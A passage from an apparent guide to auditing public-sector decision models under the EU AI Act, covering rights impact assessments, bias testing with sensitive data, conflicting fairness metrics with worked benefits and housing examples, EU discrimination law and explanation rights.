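A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. An auditor should read that description closely, because a vague one could cover almost any change.

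### The public body's own assessment

A public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk system listed in Annex III, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. The duty also applies to private companies that provide public services, and to deployers of systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six items the assessment must include. The right-hand column applies them to the city with 100 flats and 3,000 waiting households.

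| Required item | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Who sees the ranking, whether they can change a household's place, and who makes the offer |
| The period and frequency of use | At each monthly allocation for two years |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | All 3,000 households, including recent arrivals with short records |
| The specific risks of harm to them | A family loses its home because its rent arrears were missing from the data |
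| Human oversight | Two trained officers review the 50 households just below the cut-off |
| What it will do if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A named manager can suspend the ranking, and five flats stay in reserve for successful complaints |

This assessment can cover what the provider's risk file leaves out. The Dutch tax administration would have had to describe what happened to parents after a flag, and that description should have included the repayment rule and the call centre that could not explain decisions. However, officials who thought the rule was correct might not have called it a risk.

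The fourth item relies on the provider's instructions, so if those contain no error rates by group, the city may know too little to describe the risks. Article 27 does not require the city to run its own test or consult the households on the list, and it sets no level of risk at which the city must give up the system. The city sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard template, but does not need approval before using the system.

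In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work for a city with two nearly identical waiting lists. Relying on the provider's assessment is riskier when the provider wrote it for a different city, because the same ranking does more harm where a rejected family has nowhere else to go. The deployer must update the assessment if any of the six items changes.

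The Digital Omnibus also made it easier to reuse a data protection impact assessment, which data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Previously, the rights assessment had to complement that document. Now the deployer can refer to its sections or copy them, and the template from the AI Office, a part of the Commission, must allow for this. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment written mainly about privacy may barely cover harms such as losing a home, so an auditor should check the copied parts against the six items.

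### Registration and supervision

The provider must register itself and its high-risk system in an EU database before launch, and a public authority must register its own use. The authority must not use a system that it finds the provider has not registered. This is one of the Act's clearest prohibitions for public bodies, and an authority can check the provider's registration in a few minutes.

The public can see much less about systems used in policing and migration. Registrations in those areas contain fewer details and go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. A deployer's secure entry leaves out the summary of its rights assessment that a public entry includes. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a fraudster or smuggler could exploit a detailed description, but it removes public scrutiny where people find it hardest to refuse to deal with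 the authority.

The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form for providers that claim one of the exceptions to high-risk classification. These providers no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. National authorities can still request the full assessment, but journalists and claimants now have less information.

Market surveillance authorities can demand documents and the logs that the provider controls. Under Article 74 they can also see the training and test data and, if other checks prove insufficient, the source code. If an authority has sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. For policing and migration systems, member states must give this role to a data protection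 authority or to a body appointed under the same conditions.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. Since the Digital Omnibus, they request these through the market surveillance authority, which must, where necessary, get them from the provider or deployer without undue delay. They can still ask the provider or deployer directly where another law gives them that power. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were violated, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the model. This could be useful in a discrimination case, because an individual claimant can almost never test the model.

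These powers are considerable, but somebody has to suspect a problem before authorities use them, so they do not amount to a routine inspection before launch. The people a model harms often do not know why an officer picked their file. The Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement, so at least some of them will know there is something to complain about.

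### Does the Act mandate audits?

The Act requires an audit before a high-risk model is used, if "audit" means a documented test by anyone, including the developer. A provider must test its system before launch, record the results and assess them against the Act. But many people understand an audit as an examination by someone independent, and the Act does not require one for most public-policy models. European Union lawmakers state that, within Annex III, assessments by outside bodies currently apply only to biometric systems.

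There are decent reasons for self-assessment besides the developers' knowledge of their own code and data. Outside assessors with the right skills may be scarce. In Osborne Clarke's text of Article 43, the Commission must consider the capacity of notified bodies before it requires outside assessment for more systems. Waiting for a compulsory certificate could delay a useful model for months, or delay a correction to a bad one. An agency with a certificate might also stop looking for faults itself.

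A provider that assesses its own system still has to sign a declaration and keep the evidence for ten years, and it can be fined if an authority later finds that it broke the rules. Fines deter public bodies less, because each member state decides to what extent they can be fined, and any fine comes out of public money.

The Dutch experience is a good argument for independent review. The Netherlands Court of Audit found failings in six of nine government algorithms, and a competent outsider could have found many of them in a few weeks. Verma and colleagues' point that outsiders distrust internal audits applies especially when one agency builds the model, uses it and assesses its effect on people's rights.

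The case for outside review is stronger, at least for models that an authority built itself or that can interrupt someone's income. The developers' expertise is a reason for them to test first, but not a reason to prevent others from checking the result. The shortage of assessors is a better objection, though it supports starting outside review with a few models rather than exempting all of them indefinitely.

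An outside assessor would still need criteria to judge the model against. If the provider chose a maximum false positive rate of 10%, an assessor could confirm that the model stays below it, but the Act gives no basis for calling 10% too high. Independent review would catch missing tests, bad data and false statements, but a standard, a legislature or the authority itself would still have to set the acceptable level of error publicly.

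The Commission can extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8 by a delegated act, without a new law. It must consider the capacity of notified bodies and how well internal control has prevented harm. There will be hardly any evidence on the latter before 2028, so an authority that wants an independent opinion on its first high-risk model will have to commission one itself.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

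To compare a model's errors between ethnic groups, an agency must know or estimate each person's ethnic group. EU data protection law generally prohibits using data on ethnic origin, one of its "special categories", which also include religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not special categories, so an agency can test for differences by sex under the ordinary rules.

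The original Act contained a narrow exception, in Article 10(5), that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers can therefore use sensitive data now to prepare for the high-risk duties, which apply from December 2027.

The use must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must limit reuse, apply strong security such as pseudonymisation, control and document who has access, and keep other parties from seeing the data. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

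Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of systems that are not high-risk. The related recital gives the example of tools that public authorities use to score applications for permits or licences. The recital does not treat these tools as high-risk, but their biases can restrict people's rights or keep certain groups from public services. A city that scores applications for market stalls could now check whether its model wrongly rejects applicants of one ethnic origin more often than others. Police could run a similar check on a crime map if they met the conditions.

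Article 4a states that its extended permission creates no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems already have that duty under Article 10. For the market-stall score and the crime map, Article 4a removes a legal obstacle to testing but gives no one a new reason to do it, so an authority that suspects an embarrassing result can still choose not to test.

Data protection authorities had reservations about the wider permission. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. They accepted its purpose but wanted to keep the test of strict necessity and to allow the use of sensitive data outside high-risk systems only where bias could do serious enough harm. The final text requires strict necessity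 throughout. Outside the provider's high-risk duties, it covers only biases likely to affect health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This is still a broad group of cases, and the organisation that wants the data first judges whether its own case qualifies.

The authorities' caution is understandable after the Dutch tax administration failed to delete its data on dual nationality. But the childcare affair is also an argument for testing, since an agency that holds no data on origin can discriminate through postcodes or family size without noticing. Strict deletion and access rules are a reasonable compromise if someone checks that the agency follows them.

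The condition that no other party may have access to the data could make independent audits harder, because a city cannot simply send the data to a university or an auditing firm. Article 4a does not specify whether an outside auditor working under the city's instructions, on the city's computers, counts as another party. Until a court or regulator settles this, the safest arrangement is probably for city staff to run the auditor's code and share only totals for groups large enough that nobody can be identified.

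The city may also have to collect the data first, because many authorities have never recorded ethnic origin or religion. It could ask applicants, but those who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer, and the test would then miss some of the people it is meant to protect.

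## Fairness measures: definitions, proofs of conflict and choice

An agency that has data on its applicants' sex or ethnic origin still has to decide what to compare. It could compare how often the model flags people in each group, how often it flags them wrongly, or how often a flag turns out to be right. Two groups that are equal on one of these measures are usually unequal on another, and better engineering often cannot change that. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), the AI Act leaves the choice of measure to providers, standardisation and ultimately the interpretation of EU non-discrimination law.

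### Six ways to compare groups

In this table, P(flag given A) is the share of people in group A whom the model flags. P(flag given correct, A) is the share it flags among people in group A whose applications are correct.

| Measure | What it requires of groups A and B |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(flag given A) = P(flag given B) |
| Equal false positive rates | P(flag given correct, A) = P(flag given correct, B) |
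| Equal false negative rates | P(no flag given irregular, A) = P(no flag given irregular, B) |
| Equal precision | P(irregular given flag, A) = P(irregular given flag, B) |
| Calibration | P(irregular given score s, A) = P(irregular given score s, B) = s, for every score s |
| Equal selection rates within comparable cases | P(flag given r, A) = P(flag given r, B), for every type of case r |

Computer scientists call the first measure demographic parity and the last conditional demographic parity. Equal false positive and false negative rates together make up equalised odds.

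Scores can be calibrated in both groups while precision differs between them. Calibration requires each score to match the actual rate in both groups, so about 30% of the people who score 30% in each group should have irregular applications. Precision is the share of all people above the cut-off whose applications are irregular. Suppose everyone above the cut-off scores either 40% or 80%, and both scores are calibrated in both groups. If most flagged people in A score 40% and most in B score 80%, precision is lower in A.

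Other measures compare individuals. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, by van der Sangen, describes one that Rik Helwegen, then a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, developed for the City of Amsterdam. His method requires the model's result to stay the same if a person's background switches from, say, non-Western to Western. He tested it in 2019 on about 11,000 profiles of people who received income support or had a conviction for wrongly receiving benefits. Origin also influences things like where a person lives, so the method relies on estimates of what causes what instead of just switching one field in the data. An auditor who doubts those estimates needs the group measures as well.

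### One model, two groups

The benefits agency's 10,000 applications came from two groups, A and B. As before, 1,200 applications were irregular and 1,200 were flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Irregular (base rate) | 800 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| Flagged (selection rate) | 800 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| Flagged and irregular | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged but correct | 400 | 200 |
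| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 400 ÷ 7,200 = 5.6% | 200 ÷ 1,600 = 12.5% |

The agency can truthfully report that a flag is equally reliable in both groups and that the model misses the same share of irregular applications in each, but applicants in B whose applications have no irregularities are still more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in A.

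The gap follows from the base rates. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains N × p irregular applications, of which the model finds N × p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. For every irregular application it flags, it also flags (1 − precision) ÷ precision correct ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) correct applications gives the false positive rate, FPR:

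FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is (0.1/0.9) × 1 × 0.5, or 5.6%, for group A and (0.2/0.8) × 1 × 0.5, or 12.5%, for group B. The second and third factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the first, the ratio of irregular to correct applications, which is one to nine in A and one to four in B. The selection rate is p × (1 − FNR) ÷ precision, so it is twice as high in B, where the base rate is twice as high.

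### Proofs that the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, from 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When two groups have equal precision but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups.

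A developer must accept at least one of these inequalities but can choose which. In the benefits example, if the agency wants to reduce group B's false positive rate to 5.6% and keep precision at 50%, the formula requires a false negative rate of 78% in B. The model would then find only 89 of B's 400 irregular applications. For COMPAS, the same correction would have raised the false negative rate for black defendants to about 70%. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up equal precision, for example by using a different cut-off for each group.

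The formula also shows that all three measures can be equal across the two groups if the base rates are equal. They can also be equal if precision is 100%, because the model then flags nobody wrongly in either group.

Some models produce scores without applying a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across the groups for people who do not. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

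Within a group, let y be the average score of irregular applications and x the average score of correct ones. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal its base rate p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. With an imperfect model, x or y must differ between the groups. If irregular applications score 40% on average in both groups, correct ones must average 6.7% in A and 15% in B.

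The proof holds for scores from any source, so replacing the model with officials who rate applications by hand would not remove the conflict.

### How much inequality to tolerate

The proofs concern exact equality, which few authorities need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used algebra and experiments on five real datasets to examine what happens if a developer accepts differences of a few percentage points. They found many possible models with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision, even when base rates differed moderately.

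In the benefits example, with a tolerance of five points, the formula allows a precision of 48% in group A and 53% in group B, false negative rates of 47% and 52%, and false positive rates of 6.4% and 10.6%. Only testing can show whether the agency's data can support such a model.

This advice is useful for developers who would otherwise cite the impossibility results and stop trying. But when the rates are low, a tolerance in percentage points can allow a large relative difference. In the example, an applicant in B with a correct application is still about two-thirds more likely to be flagged than one in A. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three of their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The smaller the tolerance, the closer the data must come to one of those cases.

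Bell and colleagues also found that near-equality was easier to achieve when resources such as loans or interviews were limited to a small, fixed number. This is partly because an agency that flags very few people has false positive rates close to zero and false negative rates close to 100% in every group, so the gaps in percentage points must be small. The ratio between the groups' false positive rates can still be as large as before. An auditor should therefore ask for the ratio and the number of people as well as the gap.

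### Choosing a measure for the decision

The choice should start from what happens to people after the model produces its result.

**Investigation.** When a flag leads to an investigation or a stopped payment, the false positive rate should usually come first, because it measures the share of innocent people who are harmed. Chouldechova shows that if everyone flagged gets the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, innocent people in the group with the higher rate get an average extra penalty equal to the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag delays payment by 30 days, applicants in B with correct applications wait 2.1 days longer on average than those in A. This average combines many people who have no extra wait with a few who wait an extra 30 days.

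Precision still matters here because if half the flags in one group are correct but only a fifth in another, officers are investigating the second group on much weaker grounds.

When a model flags people for help such as tutoring, counselling or preventive care, a wrong flag does little harm but a missed case can do a lot, so the false negative rate matters most. Bell and colleagues describe a school that predicts which pupils will fail the ninth grade and offers them tutoring. The school may want to select equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils without passing over those who badly need the tutoring, which requires two measures. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work on four public-policy problems in which researchers made false negative rates fairer with almost no loss of precision.

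The city has a fixed capacity of 100 flats for 3,000 waiting households, so it cannot avoid missing some people in need. Fairness depends on how the ranking distributes these misses. Suppose the households belong to two groups, C and D.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Households waiting | 2,400 | 600 |
| Would become homeless without a flat | 200 | 100 |
| Flats received | 70 | 30 |
| Flats for households that would have become homeless | 50 | 15 |
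| Selection rate | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| False negative rate | 75% | 85% |

Group D receives flats at the higher rate, yet the ranking misses a larger share of its households in need. A city that checked only selection rates would conclude that the ranking favoured D. The ranking would have to find seven more households in need in D and seven fewer in C to bring both false negative rates to about 78% without finding fewer overall. An agency using a fraud score can sometimes reduce one group's errors without increasing another's, but when the number of flats is fixed, the correction takes homes from specific families. Elected councillors should therefore probably decide on it, rather than the model's developer.

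*Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that fairness measures which all seem to require equally effective help can be incompatible when they measure the benefit of that help, such as a flat, on different scales. For example, suppose support lowers the risk of homelessness by ten percentage points in two groups, one starting at 50% and the other at 20%. The benefit is equal in percentage points, but the support removes a fifth of the first group's risk and half of the second's.

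| Use of the model | Compare first | Then check |
|---|---|---|
| Flag leads to investigation | False positive rates | Precision |
| Flag leads to help | False negative rates | Selection rates |
| Ranking for a fixed number of places | False negative rates at the actual capacity | Selection rates, and the people just below the cut-off |
| Official weighs the score without a cut-off | Calibration | Average scores of people with and without the outcome |

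Some flags bring both help and investigation, such as a visit from child protection officers. The authority then has to compare both error rates and say which kind of error it considers worse.

### When the records are wrong

Four of the six measures depend on knowing which applications were really irregular, but agencies usually have only the findings of officers who checked some people more closely than others.

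The base rates of 10% and 20% in the example could come from two groups that behave identically. Suppose 20% of applications in each group are irregular, but in the past officers checked every application from B and only a random half of those from A. The recorded base rate would then be 20% in B and 10% in A. Because officers chose A's half at random, the model should flag irregular applications in A at the same rate whether or not anyone checked them, so all 400 flags in A that look wrong are right.

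| | A, according to the records | A, in reality | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 5.6% | 0% | 12.5% |

Precision is equal on paper, but the model actually flags no correct applications from A and one in eight from B. This extreme case shows that an agency could blame mathematics for a gap that its own checks created. The theorems apply to whatever base rates someone enters, and the true base rates here are equal, so the formula does not make the inequality unavoidable.

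Chouldechova acknowledges the same weakness in the COMPAS data, which record new arrests rather than new crimes. According to FBI figures for 2015, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. If police catch offenders from one group more often, every error rate in the study is inaccurate. Records from social services have similar problems. In Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool helped decide which families needed child welfare assistance. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that black families were likely to be overrepresented in its data because they were referred more often for seemingly innocuous events, such as a missed doctor's appointment.

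Adjusting the data until the base rates match is risky because it can leave a disparity that the usual measures miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports an experiment by Sariola and others in which resampling hiring data appeared to remove the disparity on those measures. A disparity of about 10% remained when they measured it with data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ in one characteristic. It is better to check a random sample from every group. Until an agency has done that, selection rates are the safer comparison because they do not depend on what officers found.

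### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law prohibits discrimination, which is not the same as requiring equality on any of the six measures. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains how that prohibition relates to fairness measures.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows it only in a few listed cases. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The authority can justify such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *Kalliri*, the EU's Court of Justice treated a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits as indirect discrimination, because the rule did not mention sex but excluded far more women than men. Neither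 form requires an intention to discriminate.

A model can discriminate directly on the basis of sex even if sex is left out of its data. In *Dekker*, the Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct discrimination, since pregnancy is inseparable from sex. In *Jyske Finans*, however, it did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin. Most models use data such as income, postcode or family size, so claims about them will mainly concern indirect discrimination.

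The Dutch data protection authority applied the test for indirect discrimination even to the childcare benefits model, which used nationality openly. It considered the higher chance of a manual check a particular disadvantage. It also said the tax administration could have used a less harmful indicator, namely whether the applicant was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered in a Dutch municipality, or had a valid residence permit. That indicator corresponds to the conditions for the allowance. An auditor can likewise check whether the law makes a suspicious input relevant and whether another indicator would match the legal conditions more closely.

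EU anti-discrimination law also has gaps that a fairness test should not copy. For access to goods and services, the directives cover only sex and ethnic origin, so they do not protect poor people from a model that works badly for them. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists many more grounds, including property, language and disability, but it binds national authorities only when they implement EU law.

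A claimant must first present enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, and the authority must then rebut it. Statistics can help but are not essential. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that face recognition software for online exams often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that her experience, together with published research on such software, was enough to shift the burden of proof to her university. An authority that has never tested its model by group would have little evidence to rebut such a presumption.

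Weerts and colleagues warn that accuracy measured on biased records does not show how well a model works, which matters when an authority cites accuracy to justify a disadvantage. The authority must also use a less discriminatory alternative if one achieves the same aim. The audit file should therefore contain the versions that the developers rejected, with their error rates by group, because the authority cannot show from the final model alone that nothing better was available.

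A fairness measure addresses only part of the legal test for discrimination. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out that a court may find discrimination in a system that looks fair on a given measure, and may accept a disadvantage that has a good justification. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that researchers are still asking what evidence would show sufficient effort to detect and correct bias under the AI Act.

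The law also limits how an authority may close a gap. In the benefits example, it could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 900 people in group A instead of 400, but that would subject 500 more innocent people to investigation and help nobody in B. In *Milkova*, the Court said that the disadvantaged group must get the same advantages as the favoured one, at least until new rules restore equal treatment. Giving each group its own cut-off is also legally risky. The Court has accepted flexible quotas that favour a disadvantaged group but rejected automatic ones, and a fixed lower bar for one group looks more like an automatic quota.

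### Measures that preserve existing inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, object in principle to equal error rates as a measure of fairness. They call a measure "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced its records without error would always pass it, because the model would then pass whatever inequality the records contained.

In the benefits example, a perfect model would flag exactly 10% of A and 20% of B. Because it would make no errors in either group, it would pass every test of error rates, precision and calibration, even if officers had produced the difference by checking B more closely. It would fail the test of equal selection rates, which Wachter and colleagues call "bias transforming" because someone must then decide whether the difference is acceptable. Of 20 measures in a 2018 review, they classify 13 as bias preserving.

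*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* argues that EU law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to treat like cases alike. If an authority knows of an unjustified inequality and uses a fairness measure that preserves it, a claimant could use that choice as evidence of discrimination, and the authority would have to justify itself. The paper does not say that such measures are illegal. It accepts them for finding technical faults, for decisions where the true outcome is exactly known, as with a biopsy result, and for decisions where the authority has already justified the disparity.

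Equal selection rates can also be too blunt a measure, because the groups may have applied for different things. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) recommends comparing selection rates within comparable cases, and uses admissions to the University of California, Berkeley as an example. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people. In the data for six departments, after adjustment for department, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight advantage for women.

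The same effect could explain the benefits example. Suppose 2,000 applicants in A and 1,500 in B have incomes that change every month, and the model flags 25% of those applications and 5% of all others. It would then flag 800 people in A (500 + 300) and 400 in B (375 + 25), which gives the original rates of 10% and 20%, even though it flags both groups at the same rate within each type of case.

Whether that excuses the difference depends on why the agency treats changing incomes as suspicious. If changing incomes cause more mistakes, the comparison is reasonable. If the agency compared people with the same number of past investigations, it would hide the bias it was looking for, since officers decided whom to investigate. Weerts and colleagues see this as a general weakness of measures that let the user choose which factors count as a justification, because the moral assumptions become less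 explicit. They also argue that no single measure or threshold can represent legal compliance, since the Court seldom relies on statistics and decides each case on its circumstances.

That reply is convincing about compliance, but it gives a benefits agency little help in deciding what to test now. Wachter and colleagues propose their measure as standard evidence for judges to interpret, which does not require a fixed threshold, so the two positions are closer than they appear. The objection to equal error rates is strong when the records come from selective enforcement but much weaker when they come from random checks, because the false positive rate then measures how often the model wrongly puts people under suspicion. An agency with doubtful records should start with selection rates, both overall and within a few types of case that the law distinguishes, and report error rates alongside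 them.

### The American four-fifths ratio

Many fairness tools issue a warning when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. This threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in the guidelines on employee selection that American federal agencies published in 1978. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb even in the United States, but researchers now apply it far beyond employment.

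EU law has no such threshold. Wachter and colleagues found that the Court uses phrases such as "considerably more" and "far more", and only occasionally gives percentages. In three cases, the Court found a presumption of discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% and 87.9% of the people at a disadvantage. In another, its Advocate General thought 60% would probably not be enough. The Court has also said that a smaller disparity can count if it persists over a long period.

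Unlike the American ratio, those percentages measure the protected group's share of all disadvantaged people. This works tolerably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. In the benefits example, group B makes up a third of the people flagged. If the agency flagged all 2,000 applications from B and at least 2,000 of the 8,000 from A, B would still not be a majority of those flagged.

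The four-fifths ratio can also give different results depending on which outcome is counted. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to qualify for compensation after dismissal. The ratio of those shares is 0.89, which passes. The shares who did not qualify were 22.6% and 31.1%, a ratio of 0.73, which would fail. The Court used neither ratio and thought the figures did not appear to show a considerable difference. In the benefits example, the agency does not flag 90% of A and 80% of B, which also gives a ratio of 0.89, but it flags B at twice A's rate. A vendor that reports a pass on the four-fifths test should therefore say which outcome it counted, and no buyer in the EU should take the result as proof of compliance.

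### Small groups and combined characteristics

These rates come from a limited number of cases, so some differences are due to chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Group B's false positive rate of 12.5% is based on 1,600 correct applications, and its interval runs from about 11% to 14%. Group A's interval runs from about 5% to 6%. The intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

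For the small minority mentioned earlier, with six wrong flags among 80 correct applications, the interval runs from about 3% to 15%. Its true false positive rate could be lower than group A's or higher than group B's. With a sample this small, a finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the model is safe for the group. To estimate a false positive rate of about 10% to within two percentage points, an auditor needs about 860 correct applications from the group. An agency that cannot collect that many could combine several years of records, or have officers review every flag in that group until it knows more.

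Very large samples create the opposite problem. With a million correct applications in each group, a difference between 5.0% and 5.1% is statistically significant but hardly matters to anyone's life. Wachter and colleagues therefore prefer reporting the size of the disparity to a pass or fail on a significance test. They also hope this will spare courts a "battle of numbers" that the side with the better statisticians would win.

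Testing many groups produces false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level on a model with no bias, the chance of at least one apparent disparity is 64%. The remedy is to list in advance the groups there is reason to worry about, test those separately, and treat the other comparisons as exploratory.

A model can also harm people with a particular combination of characteristics while appearing fair on each characteristic separately. Suppose that four groups are the same size, and the model flags 8% each of majority women and minority men, but 12% each of majority men and minority women. The rate is 10% for both sexes and for both ethnic groups, so testing sex and ethnicity separately would show no difference. In the best-known real case, *Gender Shades* by Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial face analysis programs had their highest error rates for darker-skinned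 women.

The Court of Justice has been reluctant to recognise discrimination that arises only from a combination of characteristics. In *Parris*, it held that age and sexual orientation together could not amount to discrimination if neither did so separately. A minority woman might therefore lose in court even if the model flags minority women 50% more often than other women. The authority would still be treating her badly, so an audit should test combinations of characteristics whether or not a court would consider them.

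Combining characteristics quickly makes groups too small for precise estimates. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. The agency's 10,000 applications would give each combination an average of 250, of which about 30 are irregular. With so few irregular applications, auditors could estimate a false negative rate of 50% only to within 18 percentage points. They will usually have to choose a few combinations for which there is a specific concern, such as young men from one minority if officers have checked them more often in the past.

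## Explaining an individual result: legal rights and counterfactual explanations

An applicant whose payment an agency has stopped needs to know which facts counted against her, so that she can dispute any that are wrong and change what she can. Error rates do not provide this information, because they describe how a model treats groups. Article 86 of the AI Act and Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may entitle her to an explanation.

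### The right under Article 86

Under Article 86, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making and of the main elements of the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page, this right applies only if the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and EU or national law can add other exceptions.

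The right applies even if an official made the final decision. In the housing example, the household in place 101 could ask the city how the ranking disadvantaged it and which facts about the family mattered most. The city, not the vendor, must answer, even if the vendor's instructions for use contain little about how to explain a result.

A stopped payment clearly has legal effects. A flag that only leads an officer to open a file is a harder case, because the agency could argue that it has not yet made a decision.

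It is unclear when people can start to use the right. The Digital Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date announced in the Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and until those rules apply, no system is high-risk in law. People therefore probably can't use the right before 2 December 2027.

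The transitional rule for systems already in service could make some people wait longer for the right to an explanation under Article 86. An applicant flagged by a fraud score that an agency launched in 2026 and never redesigned might not have that right until August 2030.

Courts have given little guidance so far. In November 2024 a court in Sofia asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) to interpret Article 86 in a dispute between the telecoms company Yettel and a customer, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). In December 2025 the CJEU rejected a second request in the same dispute because the Sofia court had not explained well enough why it needed an answer.

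### The right under data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. The provision refers to Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not apply to police work against crime, which has its own directive.

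Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. The consumer organisation BEUC concludes in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR right does. Article 86 would then matter most where an official actually makes the decision, as is normal in the public sector. Applicants usually cannot tell how much the official contributed, so it is sensible to cite both laws in one request.

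BEUC wants official guidelines that tell deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain one. It also wants people to be able to use the explanation in a complaint to a market surveillance authority. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement make such a complaint. In mid-2026, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board were drafting joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, according to *A view from Brussels* (2026) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

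### Three judgments

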